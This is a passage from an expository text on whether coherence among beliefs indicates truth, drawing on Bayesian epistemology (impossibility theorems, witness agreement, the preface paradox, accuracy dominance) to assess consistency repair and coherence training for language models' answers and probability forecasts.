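Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be wholly true. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, quotes their example. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several witnesses claim to have seen him commit it. She also believes that another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. Then she finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this last witness mistook for him. Adding the belief about the twin makes her beliefs more coherent because it explains the conflicting testimony. But the larger set is also more likely to contain a mistake, because the new belief doesn't follow from the others and could be false even if they are all true.

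Merricks accepted that adding beliefs to a set can't make it more likely that all of them are true, but he rejected this probability as the standard for justification. By that standard, nobody could become better justified by acquiring evidence, because new evidence means new beliefs, and the safest policy would be to believe almost nothing. Merricks proposed asking whether each particular belief becomes more likely to be true. The belief that Dunnit is guilty clearly does once the existence of a twin explains his alibi.

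A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the detective is certain about the motive and what the witnesses claimed. The probability of guilt is 0.95 if the twin story is true and 0.25 if it is false. The evidence raises the probability of the twin story from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Before the evidence about the twin | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Dunnit is guilty | 0.600 | 0.880 |
| Dunnit is guilty and the twin story is true | 0.475 | 0.855 |

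In each column, adding the twin story lowers the probability that everything in the set is true, as Klein and Warfield said. Merricks would instead compare 0.60, the initial probability of guilt, with 0.95, its probability given the twin story. A third comparison is diagonal, from 0.600 to 0.855. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson argued that this is the relevant comparison, because someone who adds a belief in response to a new report should also count the report as evidence. They gave an example in which the larger set was both more coherent and more probable.

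Charles Cross, in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), replied that Klein and Warfield's argument does not apply to BonJour's theory. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) explains the reply this way: BonJour's claim was about beliefs that a real person holds, and that have stayed coherent and stable over time while taking in observations. Klein and Warfield had calculated the probability of the bare statements. Olsson objected that Cross's version leaves open whether coherence contributes anything by itself. He suspected that only the requirement to take in observations made the beliefs more likely to be true.

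Tomoji Shogenji thought the comparison unfair because the larger set makes stronger claims. He measured coherence by how much more probable the statements are together than they would be if they were unrelated:

$$C_{\text{Shogenji}} = \frac{P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)}{P(A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n)}$$

Shogenji proposed comparing only sets with the same denominator, so that a higher score always means a higher probability that the whole set is true. Olsson replied that the denominator is part of the measure of coherence, so fixing it restricts the coherence being tested. If the denominator is 0.9, for example, the score cannot exceed 10/9. Shogenji did not base his own view on this comparison. Like Merricks, he thought individual beliefs were what mattered, but he concluded that coherence alone has no bearing on whether they are true.

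### How far the argument reaches repair

Klein and Warfield's argument concerns coherence gained by adding beliefs, whereas a constraint solver replaces beliefs. If the rules have no exceptions, the set it starts from cannot be wholly true, so any permitted replacement is at least as likely to be wholly true as the original. In the earlier river-delta calculation, the probability that all three labels were correct rose from zero to 0.35.

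That is a weak recommendation, since a set with one false label and a set with a hundred false labels both count as not wholly true. Merricks's standard is the probability of each label, and a repair can do harm by that standard, as when the solver affirmed a conclusion about river deltas whose probability was only 0.48.

The argument does apply to the step before repair, when a system like REFLEX generates more than 350 statements for a typical question. If each statement had a 0.99 chance of being true and the errors were independent, the chance that all 350 were true would be 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 3%. Each extra statement gives the solver more connections to use, but a consistent graph of that size probably contains some falsehoods.

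### Lewis's agreeing witnesses

The standard case in which agreement supports truth is C. I. Lewis's example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis reasoned that a false witness could tell any of many stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for several of them to tell the same one.

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.7 and otherwise names one of the nine others at random, so if Smith is innocent, the witness has a 1 in 30 chance of naming him. A report against Smith is therefore 21 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. It raises the odds of his guilt from 1:9 to 21:9, a probability of 0.7. How much a second report changes these odds depends on its source.

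| The two witnesses | Chance that both name Smith if he is guilty | Chance if he is innocent | Probability of guilt if both name him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report independently | 0.49 | 0.0011 | 0.98 |
| The second copies the first | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.70 |
| Each merely guesses | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two reports agree perfectly in all three cases, so we cannot tell from their content alone whether Smith's guilt is nearly certain or no more likely than before. Olsson concludes more generally that a measure based only on what the sources report is not enough to judge how probable their claims are. We also need to know at least how reliable the sources are.

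Even a small chance of copying makes the witnesses' agreement weaker evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the second witness copies the first, the probability of guilt falls from 0.98 to 0.93, so the chance that the accused man is innocent more than triples. With a 50% chance of copying, the probability of guilt falls to 0.79.

Independent agreement is weaker evidence for the yes-or-no answers that repair systems collect than for Lewis's detailed stories. Lewis's argument relies on there being many ways to be wrong, but a yes-or-no question has only one. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and two independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, both answer "yes", the probability that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

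### Whether worthless reports can add up

Lewis held that each report needs some credibility of its own before agreement can make it more likely to be true. BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if the witnesses were known to be habitual liars.

Probability theory favours Lewis, given the usual definitions. A report E of statement A has no individual credibility if hearing it leaves the probability of A unchanged. It is then equally likely whether A is true or false:

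$$P(E_1 \mid A) = P(E_1 \mid \text{not } A), \qquad P(E_2 \mid A) = P(E_2 \mid \text{not } A)$$

Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether A is true, hearing one doesn't change how likely the other is. The chance of getting both is then the product of their separate chances. A report lacks credibility if it is equally likely whether A is true or false. If both reports lack credibility, the product is also the same either way, so the two together are no evidence for A. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different but related things, such as that a suspect has a gun and that he is a professional criminal. Huemer later decided that these definitions of independence and lack of credibility were wrong, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they remain standard.

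Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, accepts the result about witnesses but denies that it refutes coherentism. He begins with a case in which twenty witnesses independently accuse Smith, one of ten suspects, and we have as much reason to think them liars as truth-tellers. Their agreement still counts as evidence, because such witnesses are more credible than they seem. A liar has nine false names to choose from, so if Smith is innocent, he gets only a ninth of the liars' accusations. If each witness is either a perfect truth-teller or a perfect liar, with equal probability, one accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. An accusation is worthless only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

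Roche then turns to doxastic coherence, the coherence of a person's beliefs. Requiring it to make beliefs more likely to be true even when they have no individual credibility means requiring this even for people whose ways of forming beliefs are much more likely to yield only falsehoods than only truths. He finds this an implausible test of coherentism. A fairer test would assume that we don't know how reliable the person is and treat the two extremes as equally likely. The theorem about worthless witnesses does not show that coherence fails that test.

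However, Roche's distinction disappears for a single yes-or-no question, because there is only one false answer. A source that is as likely to be always wrong as always right then has no individual credibility. If a hundred such sources independently answered "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct would not change.

### Two impossibility results

Two theorems show that a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and each has some credibility.

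Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider sources that each report one statement and are all equally reliable. They define reliability as

$$r = 1 - \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{statement false})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{statement true})}$$

so a source that merely guesses has r = 0 and one that never reports a falsehood has r = 1. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports arrive, that exactly $i$ of the $n$ statements are false. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every statement is true is

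$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1(1-r) + a_2(1-r)^2 + \dots + a_n(1-r)^n}$$

Their theorem is that the following four assumptions cannot all hold:

1. Coherence puts sets in a complete order, so that of any two sets, one is more coherent or they are equally coherent.
2. A set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of its statements and their combinations.
3. The order covers sets of any size.
4. The more coherent a set is, the more confident we should be that it is true, other things being equal.

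"Other things" can include the reliability of the sources and the initial probability that the whole set is true. The proof compares two sets, X and Y, each with three statements.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that none is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Probability that all are true, after reports with r = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
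| Probability that all are true, after reports with r = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Highly reliable sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is a single false statement, and Y is more likely to be true. Less reliable sources make double mistakes more often, so X is more likely to be true. The order changes at r = 0.8. A measure that ranks X as more coherent therefore gives the wrong order for highly reliable sources, and one that ranks Y as more coherent gives the wrong order for less reliable ones. A measure that ranks them as equally coherent also fails, because it implies that they are equally probable, which is true only at r = 0.8.

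Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest of the four assumptions is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence, since such a comparison may not always make sense. They also show that the contradiction disappears for pairs of statements if the pairs being compared have the same initial probability.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler case. Two witnesses report the same statement, whose initial probability is $h$. Each witness is completely reliable with probability $r$, and otherwise makes the report with probability $h$ whether or not it is true. (In this theorem, $r$ is therefore the chance that a witness is reliable, whereas Bovens and Hartmann treat reliability as a known quantity.) After both reports, the probability of the statement is

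$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

A higher starting probability does not always lead to a higher final one:

| Initial probability of the statement | Final probability if r = 0.1 | Final probability if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Witnesses are unlikely to agree on an improbable statement by guessing, so their agreement raises our trust in them. This added trust more than offsets the statement's low initial probability when r = 0.5, but not when r = 0.1.

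Olsson calls a measure informative in this case if its score for the two identical reports varies with the probability of what they report. He proves that no informative measure is truth-conducive, even if the witnesses are independent and individually credible and the comparison keeps $r$ fixed. Shogenji's measure is informative, since the score is 10 when $h$ is 0.1 and 2 when $h$ is 0.5. When $r$ is 0.1, the pair of reports that scores 10 is less probable than the pair that scores 2, although the measure rates it as more coherent.

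A rival measure avoids this theorem by giving perfect agreement a score of 1 every time. It divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is:

$$C_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)}{P(A_1 \vee \dots \vee A_n)}$$

But Olsson's 2002 paper has a different counterexample to the overlap score. In one case, two people report that a die came up one. In another, 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports a one or a two. The score is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, even though the hundred reports are much better evidence for a one.

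Defenders of coherentism have mostly questioned what the theorems hold fixed. Olsson allows the initial probability of the statements to vary, while Bovens and Hartmann can fix it. Schupbach's *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* (2007) argues that other plausible choices of what to hold fixed avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. Meijs and Douven's *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) describes several ways to resist both theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough other things fixed would make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

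Coherence may still be useful in particular cases, but the theorems imply that a designer repairing a model's beliefs cannot choose between two belief sets by comparing coherence scores alone. The better choice may depend on how reliable the model is on the subject in question, which the scores do not include.

### Weaker links between coherence and truth

Agreement among beliefs may still be a good rule of thumb for truth, even if the rule has exceptions. Hartmann and Trpin tested this with computer simulations in *Why Coherence Matters* (2023). They generated random sets of two to seven statements, defined over a range of possible worlds, and picked one world as the actual one. They counted a set as true if all its statements held in that world. They then checked how well four overlap-based measures of coherence separated the true sets from the false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better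 than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

All four measures did better than guessing, but their scores, averaged over all the set-ups, stayed below 0.75. One of the two best was Hartmann and Trpin's own, which divides the overlap by what it would be if the statements were unrelated. Because fairy tales can be highly coherent but false, Hartmann and Trpin paired every statement in the simulations with a piece of true evidence that made it more probable. Their result is therefore about coherence among statements that already have some support from the facts.

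Roche argues in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that coherence can make a belief more likely to be true, without any assumption about reliability or independence. Suppose we know only that a person holds a certain belief. If it is true, the chance that all her beliefs are true rises slightly. True beliefs are consistent with one another, and beliefs must be consistent to be coherent, so, with some further assumptions, the truth of this belief also raises the chance that her beliefs are coherent. Probabilistic support works in both directions, so learning that her beliefs are coherent raises the probability that this one is true. The increase may be tiny, and Roche does not claim that it makes the belief probable.

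His argument also requires that her beliefs could have been incoherent. A solver can remove this possibility. REFLEX's final graph is always consistent, so anyone who knows this learns nothing about the facts from seeing that the graph is consistent. The consistency of the raw answers is more informative, because those answers could have been less consistent. In the map experiment by Lin and colleagues, for example, the model with fewer contradictions before repair produced the better map.

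Coherence also doesn't guarantee that a set of beliefs containing mistakes is closer to the truth than a less coherent set. A set can score higher on probabilistic measures of coherence and still be further from the truth. The featherless fish in the swallow example showed the same problem for plain consistency.

Judging beliefs one at a time, as Merricks suggested, does not help either. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely cases, statement A is true in 40, B in 50 and C in 30. A and B are true together in 30 cases, and A and C in 19. The overlap score is 0.50 for A with B and only 0.37 for A with C. But A is true in 60% of the cases where B is true and in 63% of those where C is true, so C is slightly better evidence for A even though it coheres less with A. The other standard measures have counterexamples too, although a counterexample to Shogenji's measure requires a set of at least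 three statements.

### One model as many witnesses

A solver that weighs a model's answers against one another treats them much like testimony from a group of witnesses. A single answer is often some evidence by itself. In the BeliefBank experiment, about 54% of the statements the model affirmed were true. If only one statement in ten was true overall, a "yes" raised the probability that a statement was true from 0.10 to 0.54.

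A model's average accuracy can hide subjects on which it does worse than guessing. Roche notes that a witness may be credible about the weather but not about quantum mechanics. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some type of yes-or-no question, two independent "yes" answers lower the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.31, so a solver that counts them as support for "yes" adjusts in the wrong direction.

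Independence is harder to achieve. Bovens and Hartmann require that a report not depend on the other reports or on any fact except the one it is about. BeliefBank breaks the first condition when it adds stored answers to a new question, as in the poodle example, because the new answer then depends on the stored ones, like testimony copied from another witness.

Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents direct copying, but the same network, trained on the same text, still produces every answer. The answers may also fail to meet the second part of the definition. If a model calls a whale a fish because whales swim, its answer depends on a fact about swimming, which may also mislead it about whether whales have gills. The two wrong answers would then support each other.

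Consistency repair makes agreement even weaker evidence of truth. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". A solver explicitly changes a model's answers to make them agree, in order to find the most plausible version. But the agreement it creates is not further evidence for that version, and a later system that treated the repaired labels as separate testimony would count the same answers again.

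#### Repeated and reworded questions

A majority vote among repeated answers can even make an error more likely. In the earlier example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly denied in 126 of 200 tries that the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, so it was right at most 37% of the time. If each try had an independent 37% chance of being right, the majority of eleven tries would be right only about 18% of the time, and with enough tries the vote would almost certainly be wrong.

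Rewording a question has the same limitation if the error lies in what the model has learned about the subject. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and the model has a 10% chance of holding a misconception that makes it answer every version of the question wrongly. Without the misconception, it answers each version correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each answer is then right 81% of the time overall. The table compares this model with a group of independent sources that are also each right 81% of the time.

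| Number of answers, all "yes" | Probability that "yes" is right, independent sources | Probability that "yes" is right, possible misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 0.76 |

In the last column, a second "yes" makes the answer more likely to be true, but a long run of nothing but "yes" makes it less likely. A model without the misconception would probably have answered "no" at least once in ten tries, while a model with it answers "yes" every time. The figures assume that a misconception affects every wording. If it affected only most of them, long runs would be less suspicious but still much weaker evidence than independent agreement.

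#### How to tell shared errors from shared knowledge

Olsson points out that independent witnesses who are both fairly reliable will often agree, because both are responding to the same facts. Frequent agreement therefore does not prove that two sources share their errors. Testing for shared errors requires questions with known answers, to see whether the two sources are wrong together more often than they would be by chance.

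Suppose two ways of asking yes-or-no questions each give a wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions and both right on 64%, so an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. If instead their errors overlap so that both are wrong on 12% of the questions, both are right on 72%, and an answer they agree on is right only 86% of the time, not much better than the 80% that either achieves alone. The overlap also raises the agreement rate from 68% to 84%, even though agreement is now weaker evidence that an answer is right.

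ConCoRD uses a second model, trained differently, to judge how the first model's answers relate to each other. These judgements are independent evidence only to the extent that the second model makes mistakes on different cases from the first. Two models that learned from similar text may have picked up the same misconceptions.

The choice of questions also affects which errors a consistency test finds. A model that tends to say "no" whatever the question will give the same wrong answer to different wordings of a question, but it will contradict itself when someone reverses the comparison, as Gemini did about the river and the salt flat. A model that had the two places the wrong way round would pass that test, because its two wrong answers would agree with each other.

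## Repairing degrees of belief instead of flipping yes-or-no answers

A system such as REFLEX has to label every statement true or false. Another kind of repair gives each statement a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and removes contradictions by adjusting several credences slightly. If the constraints are true, this method, unlike flipping answers, is guaranteed to reduce the total error of a contradictory set, whichever statements are actually true and even if the original credences were badly calibrated or shared their errors.

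Credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. This notion is narrower than BonJour's coherence, because it doesn't require beliefs to support one another.

### The Brier score and accuracy dominance

The Brier score measures the error of a set of credences. If $c_i$ is the credence in statement $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, the score is

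$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_i (c_i - t_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Many studies report the average instead of the sum.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. These add up to 1.4. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent.

| | Credences 0.8 and 0.6 | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
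| The claim is false | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The new credences have a lower total error whether the claim is true or false, so we know they are an improvement without knowing which it is. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the result to other measures of inaccuracy and argued that anyone who wants accurate beliefs therefore has a reason to obey the rules of probability. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved it for every continuous score that is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real credences. The Brier score is proper. For example, someone whose real credence is 0.6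 expects a score of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and a worse score of 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. If the score used plain differences instead of squared ones, reporting 0.65 would improve her expected score from 0.48 to 0.47.

Predd and colleagues also proved that no alternative to a coherent set does at least as well in every possible case. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes an extension to scores that don't simply add up the errors on each statement, and shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

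The theorem doesn't determine a unique repair, because different scores can lead to different coherent credences. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily, would move 0.8 and 0.6 to about 0.62 and 0.38.

### Why moving credences helps and flipping answers may not

The guarantee is easier to see on a graph with the credence in the claim on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other. The model's credences are the point (0.8, 0.6). The perfect credences are (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The Brier score is the squared distance from the model's point to the perfect credences.

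The coherent credences lie on the straight line between those two corners. The nearest point on that line to (0.8, 0.6) is (0.6, 0.4), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the move reduces the squared distance to either corner by the square of its own length, which is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The score therefore falls by exactly 0.08 in both cases.

With more statements, the coherent credences fill a solid shape with no dents, whose corners are the possible combinations of facts. Moving incoherent credences to the nearest point in the shape, called projection, reduces the score by at least the square of the distance moved.

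Yes-or-no answers can occupy only the corners, where each degree of belief is 0 or 1. A model that affirms both a claim and its negation is at (1, 1) and makes one mistake whether the claim is true or false. A solver can move it to (1, 0), where it makes no mistakes if the claim is true but two if it is false. Projection would move it to (0.5, 0.5), halving its Brier score in both cases.

The river-delta example shows the same contrast. The earlier calculation gave premises A and B probabilities of 0.8 each and conclusion C 0.3. Since A and B together imply C, coherence requires the credence in C to be at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The nearest coherent credences are 0.7 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C. The table gives the Brier score for three of the seven possible combinations of facts, counting "true" as a credence of 1 and "false" as 0.

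| Actual facts | Original credences | After projection | Original answers | After the solver's flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all false | 1.37 | 1.14 | 2 | 3 |
| Only A true | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C all true | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Projection reduces the error in every row, while the flip reduces it in only one. The marginal probabilities from the earlier calculation, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.54, are also coherent, but they aren't guaranteed to reduce the error because they depend on calibration and independence. If only A were true, they would raise it from 0.77 to 0.83.

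Projection guarantees an improvement in total accuracy, but not in the accuracy of each credence. In the river-delta case, all three statements are false, so raising the credence in C from 0.3 to 0.4 moves it away from the truth. The improvements in the credences for A and B more than make up for this.

The guarantee also fails when credences are rounded to yes-or-no answers. After projection and rounding, the system will affirm A and B and deny C, which is the contradiction it started with. Projecting and then rounding can reduce the number of correct answers, too. Suppose a model has credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in two wordings of the same true claim. Projection changes both to 0.4 and reduces the error from 0.80 to 0.72, but after rounding, the model denies both wordings instead of one.

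### What the guarantee leaves out

A credence of 0.01 in a true claim is coherent if the credence in its negation is 0.99. The Brier score for the pair is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2, but projection leaves both credences unchanged. By the second half of the theorem, every other pair of credences would score worse in some possible case, so only information about the claim itself can show that these should change.

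The guarantee also requires the constraints to be true. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that a penguin is a bird and 0.05 that it can fly. Under the false rule "if X is a bird, X can fly", the second credence can't be lower than the first, so projection changes both to 0.5. The total squared error rises from 0.005 to 0.5 because the rule excludes the correct credences, which are 1 for being a bird and 0 for flying.

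Even when the constraints are true, the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. It equals the square of the distance the repair moves the credences, so credences half as far from coherence are guaranteed only a quarter as much improvement.

### The preface paradox

The logician D. C. Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book because she has checked each one carefully. In the preface she admits that the book probably contains a mistake. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but each seems reasonable.

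Suppose the book contains 100 statements, each with a probability of 0.99, and the errors are independent. The probability that all the statements are true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the probability that at least one is false is 0.63. Credences of 0.99 in each statement and 0.63 in the preface are perfectly coherent. The inconsistency appears only if the author turns them into outright beliefs by affirming whatever is more likely true than false. A stricter standard only postpones the problem. If she affirmed only what was at least 99% probable, the preface would qualify once the book had 459 statements.

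A constraint solver with log-odds penalties would remove the inconsistency by denying the preface, because that adds a penalty of 0.55, while denying any statement in the book adds 4.60. The result is the most probable consistent set of beliefs, but the expected number of mistakes rises from 1.37 to 1.63. The author could also restore consistency by giving up all 100 statements, but would lose about 99 true beliefs.

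Some philosophers conclude that a careful believer should tolerate this kind of inconsistency. Henry Kyburg rejected the principle that anyone who believes each of several statements should also believe that they are all true. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson proposed replacing consistency with a weaker requirement based on accuracy dominance, which rules out a set of beliefs if some alternative is sure to be more accurate. The author's beliefs pass this test. If every statement in the book is true, her only mistake is the preface, and she could avoid it only by affirming the whole book and denying the preface. But if exactly one statement is false, that alternative contains two mistakes instead of one.

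An objection is that a contradiction logically implies every statement, so someone with inconsistent beliefs could apparently argue for anything. A defender can reply that doubts accumulate over an argument. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses a classical result by Ernest Adams, which implies that the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. A conclusion drawn from two of the author's statements therefore has a probability of at least 0.98. To derive a contradiction, she would need all 101 beliefs as premises. Their doubts add up to 1.37, so the result guarantees no probability above zero for the conclusion.

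Hannes Leitgeb defends consistency differently, suggesting that by publishing the book the author commits herself only to the vast majority of its statements being true, which is compatible with the preface. This removes the contradiction but doesn't settle which statements she and her readers may rely on.

The number of statements in a conflict matters for repair. If $n$ statements can't all be true, coherence requires the doubts about them to add up to at least 1. Two contradictory statements can't both have credences above 0.5. Three statements with equal credences can have at most 0.67 each, while 101 can each have 0.99. A model can therefore be coherent and still be highly confident in every member of a large contradictory set, but if it is highly confident in each of two or three contradictory statements, it is too confident about at least one. The river-delta answers had doubts of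 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.7. Projection increases each doubt by 0.1, which doesn't require deciding which answer is wrong.

### Measuring incoherence by a guaranteed profit

The traditional argument against incoherent credences is that betting on them can guarantee a loss. Treat a credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A model with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation would pay $1.40 for the two tickets, but exactly one of them will pay out, so it is certain to lose 40 cents. A set of bets that guarantees the opponent a profit is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that an opponent can make a Dutch book against a set of credences if and only if they are incoherent.

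Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this theorem into a test. A program searches for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, which is 0.20 in the example above. They show that this figure also measures distance from coherence. A profit of 0.20 means that the set can be made coherent by moving each credence by at most 0.20, and that at least one must move that far.

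They asked 15 models to predict stock returns for 100 combinations of a company and a date in late 2025. The prompt gave the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate conversation. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. Buying a ticket on each of the two ranges and selling one on the combination guarantees a profit of about 0.011 per dollar staked.

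Average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005, so it can't explain even the lower figure. More closely linked questions exposed more incoherence. When the questions covered two stocks, adding questions about both together raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit by about 0.0024.

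The same model's coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. Some irrelevant remarks increased the profit about tenfold, and one of the most harmful was a user saying their gut feeling was "around 70%". Telling the model how to calculate the forecast made it less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence.

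Given these results, projection can guarantee only a small improvement for the best model. If a set of forecasts has a profit of 0.002, projection guarantees an improvement of at most 0.002², or 0.000004 per forecast, while the models' average Brier scores were around 0.2. For a set with a profit of 0.2, the limit is 0.04, which is larger than the gap between the most and least accurate models.

### Whether coherence tracks accuracy

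The more coherent models in this test were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between a model's profit and its Brier score. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models' training data may have covered the test period, which could have affected their accuracy.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a weaker relationship among earlier models. A similar betting measure had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Models that handled conditional probabilities consistently were generally better forecasters, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets, in that order. For the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, the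 correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

These correlations compare different models, and a better model may be both more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts more coherent also makes them more accurate by repairing forecasts from GPT-4o mini. For each question, their system generated related questions, asked the model about those too, and replaced its forecasts with a coherent set. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used in the repair, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

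That result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error across all the related questions. A study that scores only the original question may miss the gain. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an election example. A forecaster puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% at 0.40, and the chance of a win by at least 5% at 0.50. The second can't be more likely than the first, so projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, projection makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct, but the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

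They compared several repairs on 1,587 questions that GPT-5.1 had answered using web searches. Another model generated related questions for each, but the accuracy scores cover only the original questions.

| Method | Change in average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% |
| Model trained to revise the forecasts | −9.3% |
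| The same, without a training penalty for incoherence | −9.7% |
| The same as the −9.3% model, but without seeing the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% |

Projection and the instructed GPT-5.1 both produced perfectly coherent forecasts, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. The trained model did better on accuracy because it had learned from the outcomes of earlier questions and could read the evidence behind each forecast. When it was not given the forecaster's reasoning, it did no better than projection. Removing the penalty for incoherence made its forecasts less coherent but had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy.

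### Training on measures of coherence

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty. Developers could generate as many related questions as they liked without knowing any of the answers. If the penalty reached zero, no further test of the same credences could find an incoherence. Andrews presents this as a way to choose the rules for the wider consistency training that Pres and colleagues advocate. He stresses that it can only supplement other training, because a model could reach zero penalty with very inaccurate probabilities.

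Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text causes some of this incoherence. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim, half comes from an author who denies it, and writing style identifies the author 80% of the time. A model that predicts the text perfectly will have a credence of 0.8 in the claim when a question resembles the first author's style and 0.2 when it resembles the second's. More text of the same kind would not remove the difference, because each credence matches how often text in that style asserts the claim.

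He then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on known facts while penalising it for the profit a bettor could guarantee from negations and reworded questions. In four training runs, the median profit on negations fell from 0.237 before training to an average of 0.003, but in two runs the model's accuracy on simple chains of inference fell to chance. In such failures, some models gave everything a credence of 0.5, while others gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

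Adding a Brier penalty on statements of known truth made training more reliable, and eight of ten runs then met the stability standard set in advance. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% for models trained on facts alone, so the gain in coherence did not reduce accuracy. Without the betting penalty, the Brier penalty had already reduced the profit on negations by more than half, but it didn't make answers to differently worded questions agree.

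Training on outcomes alone can also improve coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast real events reduced its average score on a measure of incoherence based on betting by 15%, but its consistency on negations got worse.

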